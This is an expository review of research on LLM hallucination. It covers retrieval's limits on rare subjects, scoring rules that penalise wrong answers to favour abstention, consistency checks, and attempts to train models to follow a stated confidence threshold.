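Retrieval can help most with rare facts, but systems that use it still answer questions about popular subjects more accurately. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a retrieval system on questions about pictures. The system answered 74.3% of questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% when the page had fewer than 100. A second retrieval system showed nearly the same gap. Of 1,200 failures sorted by hand, 26% concerned subjects missing from the document collection. In another 12%, the system failed to find a document that was there, and in 8% the model had the right document but gave a wrong answer.

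The search programs are part of the problem. Many are neural networks that compare the embeddings of a question and a document. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier work in which such programs did much worse than keyword search on simple questions about named things, and reports that they are themselves weak on rare subjects. *RPDR* (2026) suggests that this is because many rare names differ only in small parts, and the search program gives too much weight to a familiar part, such as "John". This is much like overshadowing, except that it happens before the language model receives any text. A remedy for gaps in knowledge can therefore fail because a familiar word outweighs the one that distinguishes the name.

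Long answers leave more room for error than short ones. With web search, GPT-5 reached 95.1% on the original SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Outside programming, models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge opened the sources to check the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

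In many of the remaining errors, a model cited a real source for a claim the source did not contain. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the questions are required to have answers that do not change over time. The judge agreed with human annotators on such points 88% of the time, so some of the 30% may be the judge's mistakes. Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

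Retrieving a document helps whether the model never stored a fact, stored it but can't recall it, or favours a better-known answer, so retrieval's success doesn't show that the model lacked the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the rare facts they tested but often failed to recall them. A better test would be a reminder that describes the subject more fully but leaves out the answer, because it should help only a model that already has the fact.

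### Weakening the familiar answer

CoDA, the decoding method that gives more weight to neglected words in the prompt, comes close to being that test, because it improved recall of the dates of invented events without supplying any facts. Its gain is better evidence for over-application than retrieval's gain is for missing knowledge, even though retrieval's gain was much larger. With CoDA, more than a third of the dates were still wrong.

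The evidence on balancing the training data is mixed. Giving every task equal weight improved Hansen and Wang's world model. But Kim, Kim and colleagues trained models on data with a few contradictions, and the models were much worse at using a passage when every person appeared equally often in that data. Miao and Kearns reduced false biographies in one small model by making the data less balanced, though the same change increased them in two others.

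Users can also try to direct the model's attention to the distinguishing detail. Longer reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on pairs of similar scientists by about three quarters, but reasoning step by step did not help smaller models recall the dates of invented events. Kim, Gal and colleagues found that methods for reducing hallucinations worked far better on errors that some rewording could fix than on other errors. These remedies seem to depend on the model having the right answer available.

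### Why right-or-wrong scoring makes guessing optimal

Both explanations can recommend abstention, since a model can decline to answer whether it lacks a fact or cannot tell two facts apart. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages abstention, because even a guess that is unlikely to be right earns more points on average than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

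The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let $c$ be the probability that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining earns 0, the average score for answering is

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$. For $t=0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. Answering at 80% confidence then has an expected score of $0.8-0.2\times 3=0.2$ points, while answering at 70% has an expected score of $-0.2$. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for this case as 2, which contradicts its own formula and would set the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version correctly gives 3.

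Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question should also state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and that developers should do this in their main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. A model can then guess when the stated penalty is low and abstain when it is high. If the penalty is hidden, either a cautious model or one that guesses more often could score higher, depending on the size of the penalty.

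They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The table gives percentages of all questions, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then with an instruction to always guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

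With no rule about guessing, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When a rule favored guessing, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

In the same figures, telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised the share of questions it answered by 61.7 percentage points, but the share it got right by only 5.8 points. Abstaining had therefore prevented about ten wrong answers for every right answer lost.

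### What a consistency check costs

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to make models abstain. Each of four leading models answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system replied "I don't know". The percentages of right answers come from the paper, and the percentages of wrong answers are calculated from its scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
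|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for each right answer it withheld. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check. With the rule stated in the prompt, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

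The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model may abstain more because the prompt mentions abstention, not because of the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects in 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. Eight other open models, some with 32 billion parameters, responded only slightly better.

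This kind of abstention loses most of the correct answers. When told always to answer, the 12 models answered about 47% of the questions correctly. With a threshold of 0.5 and the extra line, they answered only about 6% correctly and about 1% incorrectly.

Moon then applied the threshold outside the model. A program asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this gave about 33% right answers and 13% wrong ones. But a filter tuned on ordinary trivia questions did badly on PopQA, scoring worse at a threshold of 0.75 than never answering. Confidence estimates can thus go wrong when the questions change, so this remedy is itself subject to a kind of distribution shift.

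Training models to follow the threshold has also proved difficult. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues put a random threshold in each prompt and rewarded the model by the rule above. The model learned to abstain, but about equally often at every threshold, even at zero, where it should always have answered.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in the training procedure. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half of the group are wrong answers and the other half are abstentions, every wrong answer ends up with a score of −1 and every abstention with +1, whether the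 penalty was one point or nine. The division therefore removes the size of the penalty, which was supposed to teach the model what the threshold means.

He and colleagues left out the division. The largest penalties could then dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds. This scaling does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers from about 55% to 41%. The model therefore lost nearly one right answer for each wrong one it avoided, and its accuracy was still below the 90% that the highest threshold requires.

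Learned abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model by a different method, and at a threshold of 0.75 the model answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share to more than 93%.

### Which errors abstention removes

Abstention seems to remove more of the errors that come from ignorance than of those that come from a competing fact, so its success may favour one explanation over the other. The model that Cheang and colleagues trained to refuse questions it could not answer refused much less often when its error depended on associations with the subject than when it did not. The consistency check probably also misses more of the errors that depend on associations, because a strong association can produce the same wrong answer twice.

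This difference does not show which kind of error is more common, because which errors a method removes depends partly on which ones it can detect. A model may also be unsure because it gives two competing facts nearly equal weight, and declining to answer would then prevent an error of over-application.

A model that lacks knowledge doesn't always decline to answer. The 4-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the SimpleQA Verified questions, so it should have declined almost all of them. But the accuracy of the answers it gave fell short of the requested level by 38 percentage points on average, hardly better than the 39-point shortfall of a model trained only to answer correctly. He and colleagues suggest that a model lacking knowledge has little basis for telling which questions it can answer. The training data may also matter, since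 it consisted of mathematics problems and questions from one other collection. Wu and colleagues had more success on SimpleQA by training a model of the same size to state its confidence as a number. Although they trained it on mathematics, its stated confidence matched its accuracy about as well as Grok 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, even though those models could correctly answer far more of the questions.
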